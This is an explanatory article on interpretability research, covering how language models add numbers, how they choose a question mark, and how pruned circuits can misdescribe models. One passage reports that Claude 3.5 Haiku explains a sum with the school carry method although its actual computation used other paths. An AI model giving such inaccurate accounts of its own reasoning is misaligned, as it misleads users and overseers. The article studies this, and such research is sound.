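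A language model that answers in one step has to compute the sum in a single pass through its layers, without writing down any carries. Many models also don't process numbers as separate digits. Llama3.1-8B has one token for every whole number from 0 to 999, so "36" is a single token in the input and "95" is a single token in the output. Models that split numbers into digits have to output the leading digit first, although the method taught in school finds it last.

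Most circuit studies use only sums whose answer is a single token. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) explains that a longer answer would mix the circuit for adding with whatever the model does to write a number over several tokens. This restricts the choice of models as well as sums. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, has no single token for most two- and three-digit numbers.

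### Where the model computes the sum

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, worked out where addition happens in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. They gave it questions such as "How much is 25 plus 7?" and replaced the outputs of MLP blocks and attention layers with those from a question with different numbers. The replacements had large effects in the first MLP block at the tokens of the two numbers, and in attention layers 11 to 18 and the MLP blocks around layer 20 at the last token.

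A large effect could mean that a block carries the two numbers or that it carries their sum. To find out which, the team patched between questions with the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. Patching a block should then have a large effect only if the block carries the numbers, because the sum is the same in both questions. With the answer held fixed, the MLP blocks in the second half of the model, at the last token, fell from 40.2% to 4.4% of the total effect of all MLP blocks (on a logarithmic scale). The attention layers with the largest effects stayed the same. Attention therefore seems to bring the two numbers to the last token, where the late MLP blocks turn them into a result. Three other models showed the same drop.

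When GPT-J had to find a number already stated in the prompt, the share of these blocks was only 8.7%, so they aren't simply where the model prepares to output any number. Checking a finished sum may also work differently from completing one. *K-MSHC* (Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty, 2025) found that the attention heads Gemma-9B uses to check sums are spread across the network and partly separate from its heads for grammar.

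The dominance of MLP blocks may explain why amplifying attention heads, which Rai and colleagues used to fix bracket errors, improved arithmetic much less. It also means that a list of important heads can't explain the addition itself, so researchers had to look inside the MLP blocks.

### Many rough rules at once

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied arithmetic in Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They gave each model bare problems such as "226 − 68 =", covering all four operations, and used only those it got right. They first found a circuit of whole components, which matched earlier findings. A few attention heads each copy information from one position to the last, and MLP blocks then produce the answer. In Llama3-8B, a probe could read the answer reliably only at the last position, and only from about the middle of the model's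 32 layers onwards.

This circuit had a faithfulness of 0.96, averaged over the four operations. The score is based on the right answer's logit divided by the highest logit of any token. If the right answer has a logit of 19 and a wrong one has 20, the ratio is 0.95, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the circuit gives the right answer.

The team then ranked the neurons inside the later MLP blocks by patching them one at a time. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for high faithfulness when the rest were mean-ablated. To see what each neuron responds to, they plotted its activation for every pair of operands. Most of the plots showed simple patterns, which the team sorted into types:

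- Range neurons are active when an operand or the result lies in some interval. One neuron in layer 24 responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180.
- Modulo neurons respond to a remainder, for example when the first operand is even.
- Pattern neurons respond to particular digits in a number.
- Some neurons respond when the two operands are identical, and others promote a small set of results in division.

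Some neurons directly raise the logits of the matching answers. Others respond to a single operand and pass on information that later layers use. Nikankin and colleagues call the collection a "bag of heuristics" because each neuron applies a rough rule and none computes the answer.

Rough rules can still single out one answer if their effects add up. Take 226 − 68 = 158, and imagine three neurons that each add 1 to the logit of every number that fits their rule:

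| Candidate answer | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 8 | Below 165 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 157 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 148 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Each rule supports some wrong answers, but only 158 satisfies all three. Promoting wrong tokens along with the right one caused errors in the bracket task, but it does no harm here as long as different rules promote different wrong answers.

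An automated version of the sorting placed 91% of the top neurons in at least one type, but the requirement was loose, since a neuron qualified if its most active prompts overlapped by more than 60% with those the rule predicts. Ablation gives better evidence. When the team zero-ablated all the neurons of one type, accuracy on problems that fit the type's rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and accuracy on other problems fell less. The model still solves most of the problems that fit the rule because other rules also support the right answer. The team then chose neurons for each problem separately, using only the rules that its operands and answer satisfy. Ablating these lowered accuracy far more than ablating as many neurons with unrelated rules. In Pythia-6.9B, ablating 25 such neurons per layer was enough to bring accuracy close to zero at every checkpoint from step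 23,000 of training to the end, so the model doesn't appear to start with another method and replace it later.

The account explains errors less well. Problems that Llama3-8B got wrong had more matching neurons on average than problems it got right, the opposite of what one would expect if the model failed because it had too few rules. The neurons' combined contribution to the right answer's logit was slightly lower for the failures, which is consistent with rules sometimes firing weakly or not at all when they should.

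*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) tested whether the rules depend on how a problem is written by giving three Llama-3 models the same problems as symbols, Python code and word problems. Llama-3-8B solved 96.9% of 2,520 multiplications in code, but only 75.4% in symbols and 65.3% in words. Even so, the most important neurons overlapped across the formats. The shared neurons were nearly sufficient for addition and subtraction when the researchers ablated the other neurons in the later layers and left attention and the earlier layers intact.

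The team also took problems that a model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer repaired more than 97% of failed additions and subtractions and 80 to 85% of failed multiplications. Copying the same number of random neurons repaired almost none. Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from the state of a shared circuit rather than from separate circuits. But the copied activations come from layer 16 onwards, and a probe can already read the answer from about layer 19, so some of the repair may come from copying a finished answer. The experiment is stronger evidence that the formats share a way of outputting results than a way of computing them.

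### Numbers on a helix

The heuristics describe what each neuron responds to, but not how the model represents the numbers in the neurons' input. To study this representation, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, ran GPT-J on the numbers 0 to 360 and looked for regularities in the residual stream after the first layer. Some parts of the activations grew steadily with the number, while others rose and fell with periods of 2, 5 and 10. These periods make sense for decimal numbers, since the last digit repeats every ten numbers and every second number is even.

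A curve that goes round in a circle while moving steadily along a line is a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled each number as a point on a generalised helix, with one line and four circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100:

helix(a) = C · B(a)

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

Here a is the number, B(a) is a list of nine values computed from it, and C is a matrix, fitted at each layer, that turns the nine values into a vector in the residual stream. (For whole numbers the third value is always zero.)

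On this representation, a model can add by rotating. Each circle works like a dial on which a number has an angle, and adding two numbers means adding their angles. Full turns drop out, just as four hours after ten o'clock is two o'clock. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, a name from earlier work on tiny networks that add numbers modulo some fixed value. For 36 + 59 the dials read as follows:

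| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Sum, without full turns | What it implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | the answer is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | it is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | it ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | it is 95 or 195 |

The linear part of the helix then separates 95 from 195. The dial with period 100 and the line would be enough if the model were perfectly precise, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on that dial. They are 36 degrees apart on the dial with period 10, so the faster dials protect against small errors. Kantamneni and Tegmark think this is why models use circles at all. They fitted a straight line to GPT-J's representations of the numbers below 100, and it matched them closely (R² = 0.997). But adding along this line gave the right answer for less than 20% of the sums up to 100, while GPT-J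 gets more than 80% right.

A formula can fit activations well without capturing what the model uses, so the researchers tested the helix by patching. They ran the model on a sum with the wrong first number and replaced the residual stream at that number's token. Inserting the true activations for the right number raised the right answer's logit by 8.34 at the best layer. Inserting the helix formula's approximation raised it by 7.21, or 86% as much. An approximation from the first nine principal components (the directions along which the activations vary most) raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial with as many terms raised it by 3.09. The helix had no such effect when the researchers shuffled the order of the numbers before fitting, so the formula isn't flexible enough to fit just anything. Removing the helix directions from the residual stream did about as much damage as removing the whole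 vector.

They then traced the sum through GPT-J's 28 layers:

1. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of the two numbers to the last token.
2. The MLP blocks of layers 14 to 18 combine them into the helix of the sum.
3. The MLP blocks of layers 19 to 27 read that helix and raise the logit of the answer.

Patching 20 of the 448 heads had 83.9% of the effect of patching them all, and patching 11 of the 28 MLP blocks had 95% of the effect of patching every block. With all but about 1% of the neurons mean-ablated, the model still solved 80% of the problems. The inputs to the remaining neurons rise and fall with the two numbers and with their sum, again mainly with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. Replacing the real inputs with fitted waves that have these periods kept about 75% of the performance.

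The account has a gap in its second step. To get the position of the sum on a dial from the positions of the two numbers, a model has to compute something equivalent to

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

which involves multiplying values from the two numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find where GPT-J does this. They have good evidence that the helices of the two numbers go in and the helix of the sum comes out, but the rotation in between is a hypothesis.

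The evidence is also weaker for other models and tasks. All three models studied represent the input numbers on a helix. However, the helix of the sum explains less in Llama3.1-8B, which adds with 98.0% accuracy, than in GPT-J (80.5% accuracy) or Pythia-6.9B (77.2% accuracy). The researchers suggest that Llama's different type of MLP block allows other methods alongside the clock. In GPT-J, the helix also did worse than principal components at multiplying by 1.5 and dividing by 5.

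### Two paths to 95

Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59, using an attribution graph of the features active on that prompt. To interpret the features, they ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and plotted when each feature was active. The attribution graph has two main paths that run in parallel.

One path estimates the size of the sum. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for adding two numbers of roughly those sizes, which in turn activates a feature for a sum near 92. The other path finds the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that pair of endings, which activates a feature for a sum ending in 5. The two results together determine the answer. If the estimate of 92 is right to within five, the sum lies between 87 and 97, and 95 is the only number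 in that range that ends in 5. No feature has to represent a carried 1, because the size estimate already includes it. (The full graph is less tidy, with a third path of intermediate precision.)

The feature for a pair of endings works like an entry in a memorised table of one-digit sums. Anthropic showed why a model needs such a step in between. Before its nonlinearity, a feature's input is a contribution from the first number plus a contribution from the second. Write p for the first contribution and q for the second. Then

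[p(1) + q(4)] + [p(2) + q(3)] = [p(1) + q(3)] + [p(2) + q(4)]

because both sides contain the same four terms. A feature is active when its input is positive. If it is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so at least one bracket on the right must be positive too. The feature is then also active for 1 + 3 or for 2 + 4, which don't add up to 5. A single step therefore can't produce a feature that detects exactly the sums equal to 5. A model can get round this by first detecting particular pairs and then, in a later layer, combining all the pairs with the same sum.

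The researchers tested the graph by reversing the sign of selected features in the model. Reversing the features for a number ending in 6 made the last-digit path collapse but left the size path mostly intact, and the model answered 98. It looks as if the model had added 9 to 9 and kept the original size. But reversing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, while the same reasoning predicts 92, and Anthropic warns against reading much into the exact digits. Reversing the features for the rough size of the inputs disrupted the size path but did not affect the last digit. These results are stronger evidence that the two paths are separate than they are for any precise account of how the paths combine.

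The pair feature for 6 and 9 is also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In a list of astronomical measurements, each lasting 38 or 39 minutes, it is active where the model predicts that a period starting at minute 6 will end at minute 45. It is also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year. The journal's volumes are numbered by year, so adding 36 to 1959 gives the publication year, 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that the model uses the same feature to compute the year, and it suggests that Haiku learned something more general than completing prompts with a plus sign. How the model recognises that a citation calls for addition is still unknown.

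A model can also use the result of an addition as an intermediate step. Given the code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", Haiku correctly continues with 27. The features for 4 + 5 push towards the answer 9, but features that detect the type of expression activate a further step in which the model multiplies the 9 by 3.

When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got 95, it described the school method, including the carried 1. The graph for its original answer contained the same size and last-digit features as before, and nothing like that method. According to Anthropic, a model learns to explain sums by imitating the explanations in its training text, but learns to compute them through whatever adjustments make its predictions more accurate. Nothing in training forces the explanation to match the computation, so an explanation written after the answer is poor evidence about how the model reached it.

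### One mechanism or several?

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that models have no single algorithm for addition, while Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that they have one and name it. The two teams nevertheless studied some of the same models, including GPT-J, and agree that attention brings the numbers to the last token and late MLP blocks do the rest. Much of the disagreement is about the level of description. The three accounts line up as follows:

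| Information about the sum | Heuristic neurons | Helix | Graph for 36 + 59 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last digit | modulo and pattern neurons | dials with periods 2, 5 and 10 | last-digit path |
| Rough size | range neurons | the line and the dial with period 100 | size path |

A neuron that reads the dial with period 10 and is active only near one angle responds to every sum with a certain last digit, so a plot of its activations looks like a modulo heuristic. A neuron that reads the slow dial responds to a range of sums. The helix thus describes the number representation that the neurons read, and the heuristics describe what individual neurons do with it. Anthropic sees both resemblances and treats its own features as high- and low-precision versions of the separate dial calculations.

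The limit that Anthropic derived also applies to the missing multiplication, which is needed to combine the helices of two numbers into the helix of their sum. One layer of neurons can't respond to the sum alone. Features for particular pairs of numbers are one way around this limit. It is not known whether GPT-J uses something similar between its layers 14 and 18, but an experiment could settle the question.

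The helix and heuristics accounts still differ. A true rotation would treat all pairs of numbers alike, while a collection of learned rules can have gaps and exceptions. The fitted waves retained about 75% of the neurons' performance, so some of the neurons' behaviour may not be periodic. Some of Haiku's important features, such as those for results that begin with 9, don't fit the helix formula. The helix account is also strongest for addition and subtraction, while Nikankin and colleagues found heuristics for all four operations. They reported that about 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), which looked for separate groups of neurons behind the units, tens and hundreds digits of an answer, also found largely different neurons for addition and subtraction.

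The helix and the heuristics are best read as two descriptions of the same computation for one-token addition in GPT-J. The case for this is weaker in Llama models, and nobody has applied all three methods to the same model. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) calls a unified understanding of arithmetic in language models an open problem.

### Wrong answers and longer numbers

When GPT-J gets a two-digit addition wrong, its answer is 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute these errors to the final step, where the model's logits rise and fall with a period of 10 across the possible answers. The numbers 10 above and 10 below the right one therefore also score highly, and a general slope towards smaller numbers makes the lower one the more common error. A forgotten or extra carry could also put an answer off by 10. But if the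 model forgot to carry, answers that are 10 too low should be especially common when the last digits add up to 10 or more, and the researchers found that they were not.

A scheme that combines a rough size with an exact last digit would fail in the same way. If the size estimate for 36 + 59 were 88 instead of 92, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 85. This kind of error doesn't depend on whether the sum has a carry, which agrees with the check's result.

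With longer numbers the carry is harder to avoid. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, gave the newer model Qwen3-4B 10,000 problems, each with three ten-digit numbers to add. Qwen3 has a separate token for every digit and writes the answer from left to right, so at each position it needs the carry from columns that it has not yet written out. For 123 + 392 + 136, the hundreds column adds up to 5, the tens to 14 and the units to 11. The exact amount flowing into the hundreds column is

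14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51

and the carry is the whole part of this number, 1. The hundreds digit is therefore 5 + 1 = 6, and the full answer is 651. Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates the amount, here 1.51, as a continuous quantity with some noise and then rounds it down. If δ is the fractional part of the amount and σ the size of the noise, the chance of a wrong carry is

P(error) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ)

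where Q(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x. The model should make almost no errors in the middle between two whole numbers and many close to one. Fitting the formula to the observed off-by-one errors gave σ ≈ 0.05 and a reasonably good match (R² = 0.80). At 1.51 the formula predicts practically no errors. At 1.98, where the next whole number is only 0.4σ away, it predicts an error about 34% of the time.

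Wen and colleagues used probes to read both the column's own sum and the incoming amount from the last layer, and the probes were less accurate on the incoming amount. Qwen3-4B got 86.3% of digits right. Recomputing each digit from the probe's column sum and the true carry gave 96.0%, while using the true column sum and the probe's carry gave only 90.5%. Because a probe may pick up information that the model doesn't use, the team also pushed activations along the direction that separates a lower carry from a higher one. This changed the digit that the model favoured, and activations near a boundary between carries needed a smaller push than those far from it. These results support the idea of a continuous estimate, though the team acknowledges that it has not identified the circuit that computes it.

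A model with multi-digit tokens can still represent individual digits. In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan (2025) found that probes on LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct could read off first the structure of the problem, then features of the computation and then, in deeper layers, the separate digits of the sum. The correct token reached the top of the model's ranking after that. These results show the order in which information becomes readable, but they provide little evidence about which parts of the model compute it.

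Transformers can learn to carry explicitly. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small transformer trained only to multiply four-digit numbers, with a space before each digit of the answer. At each space, the model represents the carry needed for the next digit. The paper attributes the difference from large language models to the larger models' training data, which never required them to carry systematically.

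Another way to make room for a carry is to let the model write out its working. In later passes it can read the digits and carries it has already written, so it can use the school method without doing the whole sum in one pass. Studies of one-token answers deliberately exclude this. Kantamneni and Tegmark, for example, told GPT-J to output only a number. The circuits found in these studies explain sums done in a single pass, and a model that writes out its working may use quite different steps for the same sum.

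## How does a language model recognise a question?

Telling a question from a statement has no standard algorithm, unlike matching brackets or adding numbers. Many English questions put an auxiliary verb before the subject, as in "do you want that key", and many begin with a word such as "why" or "who". Neither clue is decisive. For example, "that is why I want the key" contains "why" but ends in a full stop. A language model has to weigh such clues to predict the punctuation mark at the end of a sentence.

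The most detailed circuit for this choice comes from *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026), which also gives reasons to doubt it. Drori replicated the weight-sparse training and pruning that Gao and colleagues had used to find circuits for quotation marks and brackets. The pruned circuits looked just as readable, but several of them worked differently from the models they came from. Drori did the work in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic and published it on the forum LessWrong on 9 February 2026.

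### Choosing between two marks

Drori trained four small transformers, each with two layers, on 2 billion tokens of simple stories. One was dense, and the other three were sparse, with between one in 500 and one in 64 of their weights nonzero. The prompts for the question task are short sentences from the same stories, such as "why do you want that key?" and "that is why I want the key." The model reads all the words in the sentence and has to predict the punctuation mark that ends it.

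A sentence qualified only if the dense model gave the right mark a probability above 30% among all tokens, and above 80% when the full stop and the question mark were the only options. This filter ensures that there is a behaviour to explain. It also removes the sentences where the dense model's prediction was uncertain, which are probably the ones where a simple rule would fail.

Pruning then looked for a small set of nodes with a low loss on these sentences, where the loss compares only the two marks:

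loss = −ln [ e^(right) / (e^(right) + e^(wrong)) ]

Here "right" and "wrong" stand for the logits of the correct and the incorrect mark. If "?" has a logit of 3 and "." has a logit of 1 after a question, the right mark has a two-way probability of 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. Like the logit difference between two names, this loss ignores all other tokens, so the circuit doesn't have to predict that the sentence is over.

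Sparse weights helped less on the question task than on Drori's other two tasks, which both involve choosing a pronoun. All three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same loss on the pronoun tasks, but only two did on the question task, and the reduction was smaller.

### A detector for word order

The circuit that Drori describes comes from the sparse model whose residual stream has 1,024 dimensions. Its central part is one attention head in the second layer. In any attention head, a query at the current token and a key at each token read so far determine how much attention that token receives, and a value at each token determines what the head copies from it. In this circuit each of these is a single number:

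- The value is positive on the question words "why", "are", "do" and "can", and negative on pronouns.
- The query is positive, and the key gets smaller from the start of the sentence to the end, so the head attends most to the earliest words.

The head's output is the sum of the tokens' values, each weighted by the attention that token receives. The question word or the pronoun, whichever comes first, therefore has more influence on the sign of the output.

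These numbers are invented to show the arithmetic. Suppose the value is +1 for a question word, −1 for a personal pronoun and 0 for any other word. The attention score is 0 at the last word and rises by 1 with each step back towards the start. For a five-word sentence, the scores are 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the softmax turns them into attention weights of 0.636, 0.234, 0.086, 0.032 and 0.012.

| Sentence | Contributions | Output |
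|---|---|---|
| do you want that key | 0.636 − 0.234 | +0.402 |
| you do want that key | −0.636 + 0.234 | −0.402 |
| why do you want that key | 0.634 + 0.233 − 0.086 | +0.781 |
| that is why I want the key | 0.086 − 0.032 | +0.054 |

The first two sentences contain the same words and get opposite signs. The last one is a statement with a slightly positive output, because "why" comes before "I". Both words come late and receive little attention, however, so a later node could still separate this sentence from the questions with a threshold a little above zero. (If the value node also treats "that" as a pronoun, the output is clearly negative.)

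Later in the circuit, an MLP output that Drori calls node 1455 contributes to the final decision. In the pruned model, it is negative on questions and close to zero on everything else. It suppresses the logit of "?", so a negative activation presumably raises that logit.

This is plausible as an account of English, which forms most yes-or-no questions by swapping the subject and the auxiliary. However, Drori considers the account incomplete. The key only roughly decreases along the sentence, which suggests that the real attention pattern is more complicated than "earlier words count more".

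### The same node in the full model

All the activations in that description come from the pruned model, in which every node outside the circuit is zero. Drori found that in the original model, node 1455's activation at the last word doesn't predict whether the sentence is a question, so it can't be helping that model choose the right mark in the way the circuit suggests.

A node can change its role like this because its activation depends on all its inputs. Suppose that in the full model it adds up a weak question signal and several stronger signals about other things. The total is then a poor indicator of whether the text is a question. Pruning turns the node into a clean question detector by setting the other signals to zero.

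Drori found the same problem in circuits for a simplified indirect object task, with prompts such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". One node was negative on female names in the pruned model but positive on male names in the original. Another node in the pruned model detected the gender of the first name and adjusted the logit of "him" accordingly. In the original model, its activation at the last token didn't depend on the first name.

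The comparison for the question task covers node 1455 but not the attention head before it. The original model may well use that head to detect word order and pass the result on by another route, or it may use quite different clues. The pruned circuit's low loss is consistent with either possibility.

### What else pruning can find

If pruning can give a node a new role, it might also produce circuits for behaviour the model never learned. Drori tested this with a nonsense version of a pronoun task. In the ordinary version, the model continues "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" and a similar sentence about Mia with "she". In the nonsense version, the right continuation is "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, as in "when rita went to the woods, when". About 30 nodes were enough for a loss below 0.05, or a probability of about 95% for the right token. The loss covered the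 whole vocabulary, so the circuit had to make the nonsense word the model's clear first choice.

The real task needed only about 10 nodes for a similar loss. Drori finds the difference somewhat reassuring, and it suggests a useful control, since a circuit deserves more trust if it is much smaller than those pruning finds for nonsense tasks. Still, 30 nodes is small by the field's standards, and someone who saw only that circuit's size and loss would have counted it a success.

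Pruning can do this without changing any weights because choosing nodes is a form of fitting. There are about 10^57 ways to pick 30 nodes out of 1,000, and these models have more nodes than that. Drori points to earlier research in which a similar search over networks with random weights found subnetworks that did well on vision tasks. One commenter objected that this was just the lottery ticket hypothesis, the finding that large untrained networks contain small subnetworks that learn well. The commenter argued that you would find a usable screw if you searched enough random pieces of metal, and that this would be no evidence against screws. The commenter withdrew the point after someone replied that the lottery ticket subnetworks still go through training, while the ones in the vision research worked without it.

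A circuit can also leave out a step that the original model performs. In one circuit for the ordinary pronoun task, the only attention head attends equally to all tokens, because pruning removed every query and key node. In the original model, the same head attends strongly from the last token to the name. The circuit still works because its remaining values are large on names and close to zero elsewhere, so their average over the sentence carries information about the name alone. Drori concludes that the circuit misses a crucial part of the original computation, namely how the model finds the name.

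### One hundred runs of the same search

The simplified indirect object task allowed a more direct test, because two different rules fit the prompts that Drori used for pruning. In all of them the two names had opposite genders. A circuit could therefore output the pronoun that matches the first name, which is the correct rule, or the pronoun of the gender opposite to the second name. Only prompts with two names of the same gender tell the rules apart:

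| Prompt | Match the first name | Opposite of the second name |
|---|---|---|
| when leo went to the shop, mia urged | him | him |
| when leo went to the shop, alex urged | him | her |

Alex counts as a male name in these stories. The sparse model with 3,072 dimensions gave the right pronoun an average of 89% of the combined probability of "him" and "her" on opposite-gender prompts and 81% on same-gender prompts, so it must have relied mainly on the first name.

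Drori ran the pruning 100 times on this model, varying only the random starting point and the order of the data, and kept the 77 runs that reached a loss below 0.15. All 77 circuits did well on the prompts used to find them. On same-gender prompts, many gave the right pronoun a probability near zero, so those circuits implemented the wrong rule.

Adding same-gender prompts to the pruning set would have excluded this mistake. But Drori could anticipate it only because the task is simple enough for someone to list the competing rules in advance, which nobody can do for most behaviours. The disagreement between runs is also a problem, because a researcher who had pruned only once would have obtained a small, readable circuit with a low loss, and whether it was the correct one would have depended on the random seed.

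### Rescaling a weak signal

Layer normalisation may be part of the explanation. It rescales the residual stream to a standard size before the next part of the model uses it, so pruning could make a small share of the nodes appear sufficient. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 50 nodes in the full model each add 0.1 in the direction that raises the right token's logit, for a total of 5. If the whole vector has size 10, dividing by 10 leaves a signal of 0.5. If pruning keeps five of the 50 nodes, they add only 0.5, but if removing everything else has shrunk the vector to size 1, dividing by 1 also leaves a signal of 0.5.

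Drori confirmed that the residual stream is smaller in pruned models just before the final normalisation. Drori then froze the scales by recording the number that the original model divides by and using it in the pruned model too. In the invented example, the five remaining nodes would then supply 0.5 / 10 = 0.05 instead of 0.5. As expected, circuits with frozen scales needed many more nodes to reach the same loss.

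However, freezing did not reliably lead to the correct rule. With frozen scales, the circuits from the 3,072-dimension model did better on same-gender prompts, while those from the 1,024-dimension model did worse. The second result surprised Drori, who still considers freezing right in principle. Each set of 100 runs followed a single search for good pruning settings, so lucky settings for one model and unlucky ones for the other could have produced the difference.

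### How far the criticism reaches

Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed, but that the results provide little evidence about whether training models with sparse weights is a good idea. Researchers should stop treating a smaller circuit at the same loss as progress in itself, because optimising for that alone favours appealing but wrong explanations.

Drori's experiments also used a different ablation method from the original work. Gao and colleagues used mean ablation, but Drori used zero ablation because it usually gave much smaller circuits. One commenter was surprised by this finding, having generally seen smaller circuits with mean ablation. In hindsight, Drori thinks mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, though with around 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun to a name. Because the methods differed, the failures show how this kind of search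 can go wrong, but not how often it did in the original circuits. The circuit for nested lists has independent support, since it predicted mistakes that the full model then made, but the question circuit has no comparable support.

Another commenter, whose team splits models into parameter subcomponents, had seen similar failures in that work. The commenter argued that in a large enough graph, one can get almost any output by removing nodes that matter but whose effects cancel out, and suggested adversarial ablation, in which an opponent chooses which of the discarded nodes to remove. The team's later *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* reports that this greatly changed which parts appeared to matter, and treats the result as a reason to doubt most other methods of finding subnetworks.

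It is less clear how to score faithfulness directly. Drori ranked the original model's nodes by how much ablating each one raised the loss, and checked how many of the top 20 were in the circuit. Every circuit scored badly. But many of the missing nodes were active almost everywhere and had no recognisable meaning, so they may only keep the activations in their normal range. A circuit could perhaps omit them and still describe the decision correctly. Drori expects attribution graphs to be more faithful, because their pruning doesn't optimise directly for the model's predictions, but did not test this.

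### Evidence from larger models

There is little evidence on how larger language models choose a question mark. Most related studies look at a different property of questions, or show that a model represents a property but not that the model uses it.

The best causal evidence comes from Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*. They studied Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters, using pairs such as "Who did the man like", which calls for "?", and "did the man like", which calls for a word such as "him". For each position and layer they searched for a direction a in the activations that carries this difference, and tested it by changing the activation b of one sentence to

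b + (s · a − b · a) a

where s is the activation of the other sentence and a has length 1. This copies the value along a single direction and leaves the rest of b alone. If the direction carries the relevant information, the model should switch from "him" to "?" or back.

Directions found in this way also worked on other constructions, including sentences like "It was the boy that the man liked", and had much less effect on two control tasks. The models therefore appear to use partly the same mechanism across these constructions to detect that an earlier word has taken the place of the verb's object. This is different from recognising a question, since "did the man like him" is also a question, but its object is in the usual place. The model predicts "?" after "Who did the man like" because the sentence is complete.

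*LinguaLens* (Jing, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reports results consistent with the idea that a model detects word order before it recognises a question. The team used sparse autoencoders to look for 145 linguistic properties in Llama-3.1-8B. Features for swapping the subject and the auxiliary were among the most prominent in layers 3 to 8, and features for questions and for tags such as "isn't it" were among the most prominent in layers 9 to 16. However, the layer comparison used only 50 English sentences, and the team did not intervene on the question features. The model may use word order to recognise questions, or it may detect the two separately.

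Probes can also distinguish between kinds of question, but simpler clues may explain some of their success. In *Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations*, Kokot and Poelman (2025) trained probes on Glot500-m, a model that reads whole sentences rather than predicting the next token. The probes had to separate yes-or-no questions from questions with words like "who" in seven languages. In English, the best probe was right 97.3% of the time, compared with 83.6% for a classifier that used only weighted counts of word fragments. In Arabic, which has a particle that marks yes-or-no questions, the same kind of classifier was right 97.4% of the time and the best probe 85.7%.

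Language models may also have no single "question" signal. In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B to tell rhetorical questions from genuine ones, using posts from Twitter and Reddit. A probe trained on one source ranked a random rhetorical question from the other above a random genuine one about 70 to 80% of the time. But when probes from the two sources ranked the same posts, their lists of the most rhetorical ones often shared less than a fifth of their combined entries. Some probes responded to the stance of a long argument and others to the form of a single sentence.

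Once the question mark is in the text, models can use it for other purposes. Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of features, lists one in GPT-2 that responds to questions ending in a question mark and raises the logits of "Answer" and "Well", both natural ways to begin a reply. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) trained three models to answer questions about short sets of facts and rules, then zero-ablated the activations at chosen tokens. In GPT-2's last five layers, accuracy stayed high when they kept only the question mark's activations and collapsed when they ablated only those. By then, the question mark's activations evidently held the information the model needed to answer. Gemma had no layer in which the full stops and question mark together were both necessary and sufficient.

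## What does a circuit that passes its tests establish?

Several of the pruned circuits for pronouns and question marks had a low loss and still misdescribed the models they came from. Passing one test can't settle everything, because researchers make at least five different claims about circuits, and each needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Test | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The circuit can do the task (sufficiency) | Ablate everything else | The circuit's output differs from the full model's |
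| The model needs the circuit (necessity) | Ablate the circuit and leave the rest running | The model still does the task |
| Nothing in the circuit is spare (minimality) | Remove its parts one at a time | The circuit does as well without some part |
| It is the only such circuit (uniqueness) | Search for another with little overlap | A different circuit passes the same tests |
| It holds outside the template (generality) | Run it on prompts built differently | The circuit fails where the full model succeeds |

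Whether a circuit is sufficient for a task is largely independent of whether it is necessary. If a model has two parallel routes to the right answer, each route is sufficient but neither is necessary. The token embeddings are necessary for every task but can't perform any of them alone. The faithfulness score usually reported with a circuit is evidence only about sufficiency.

### How the ablation changes the score

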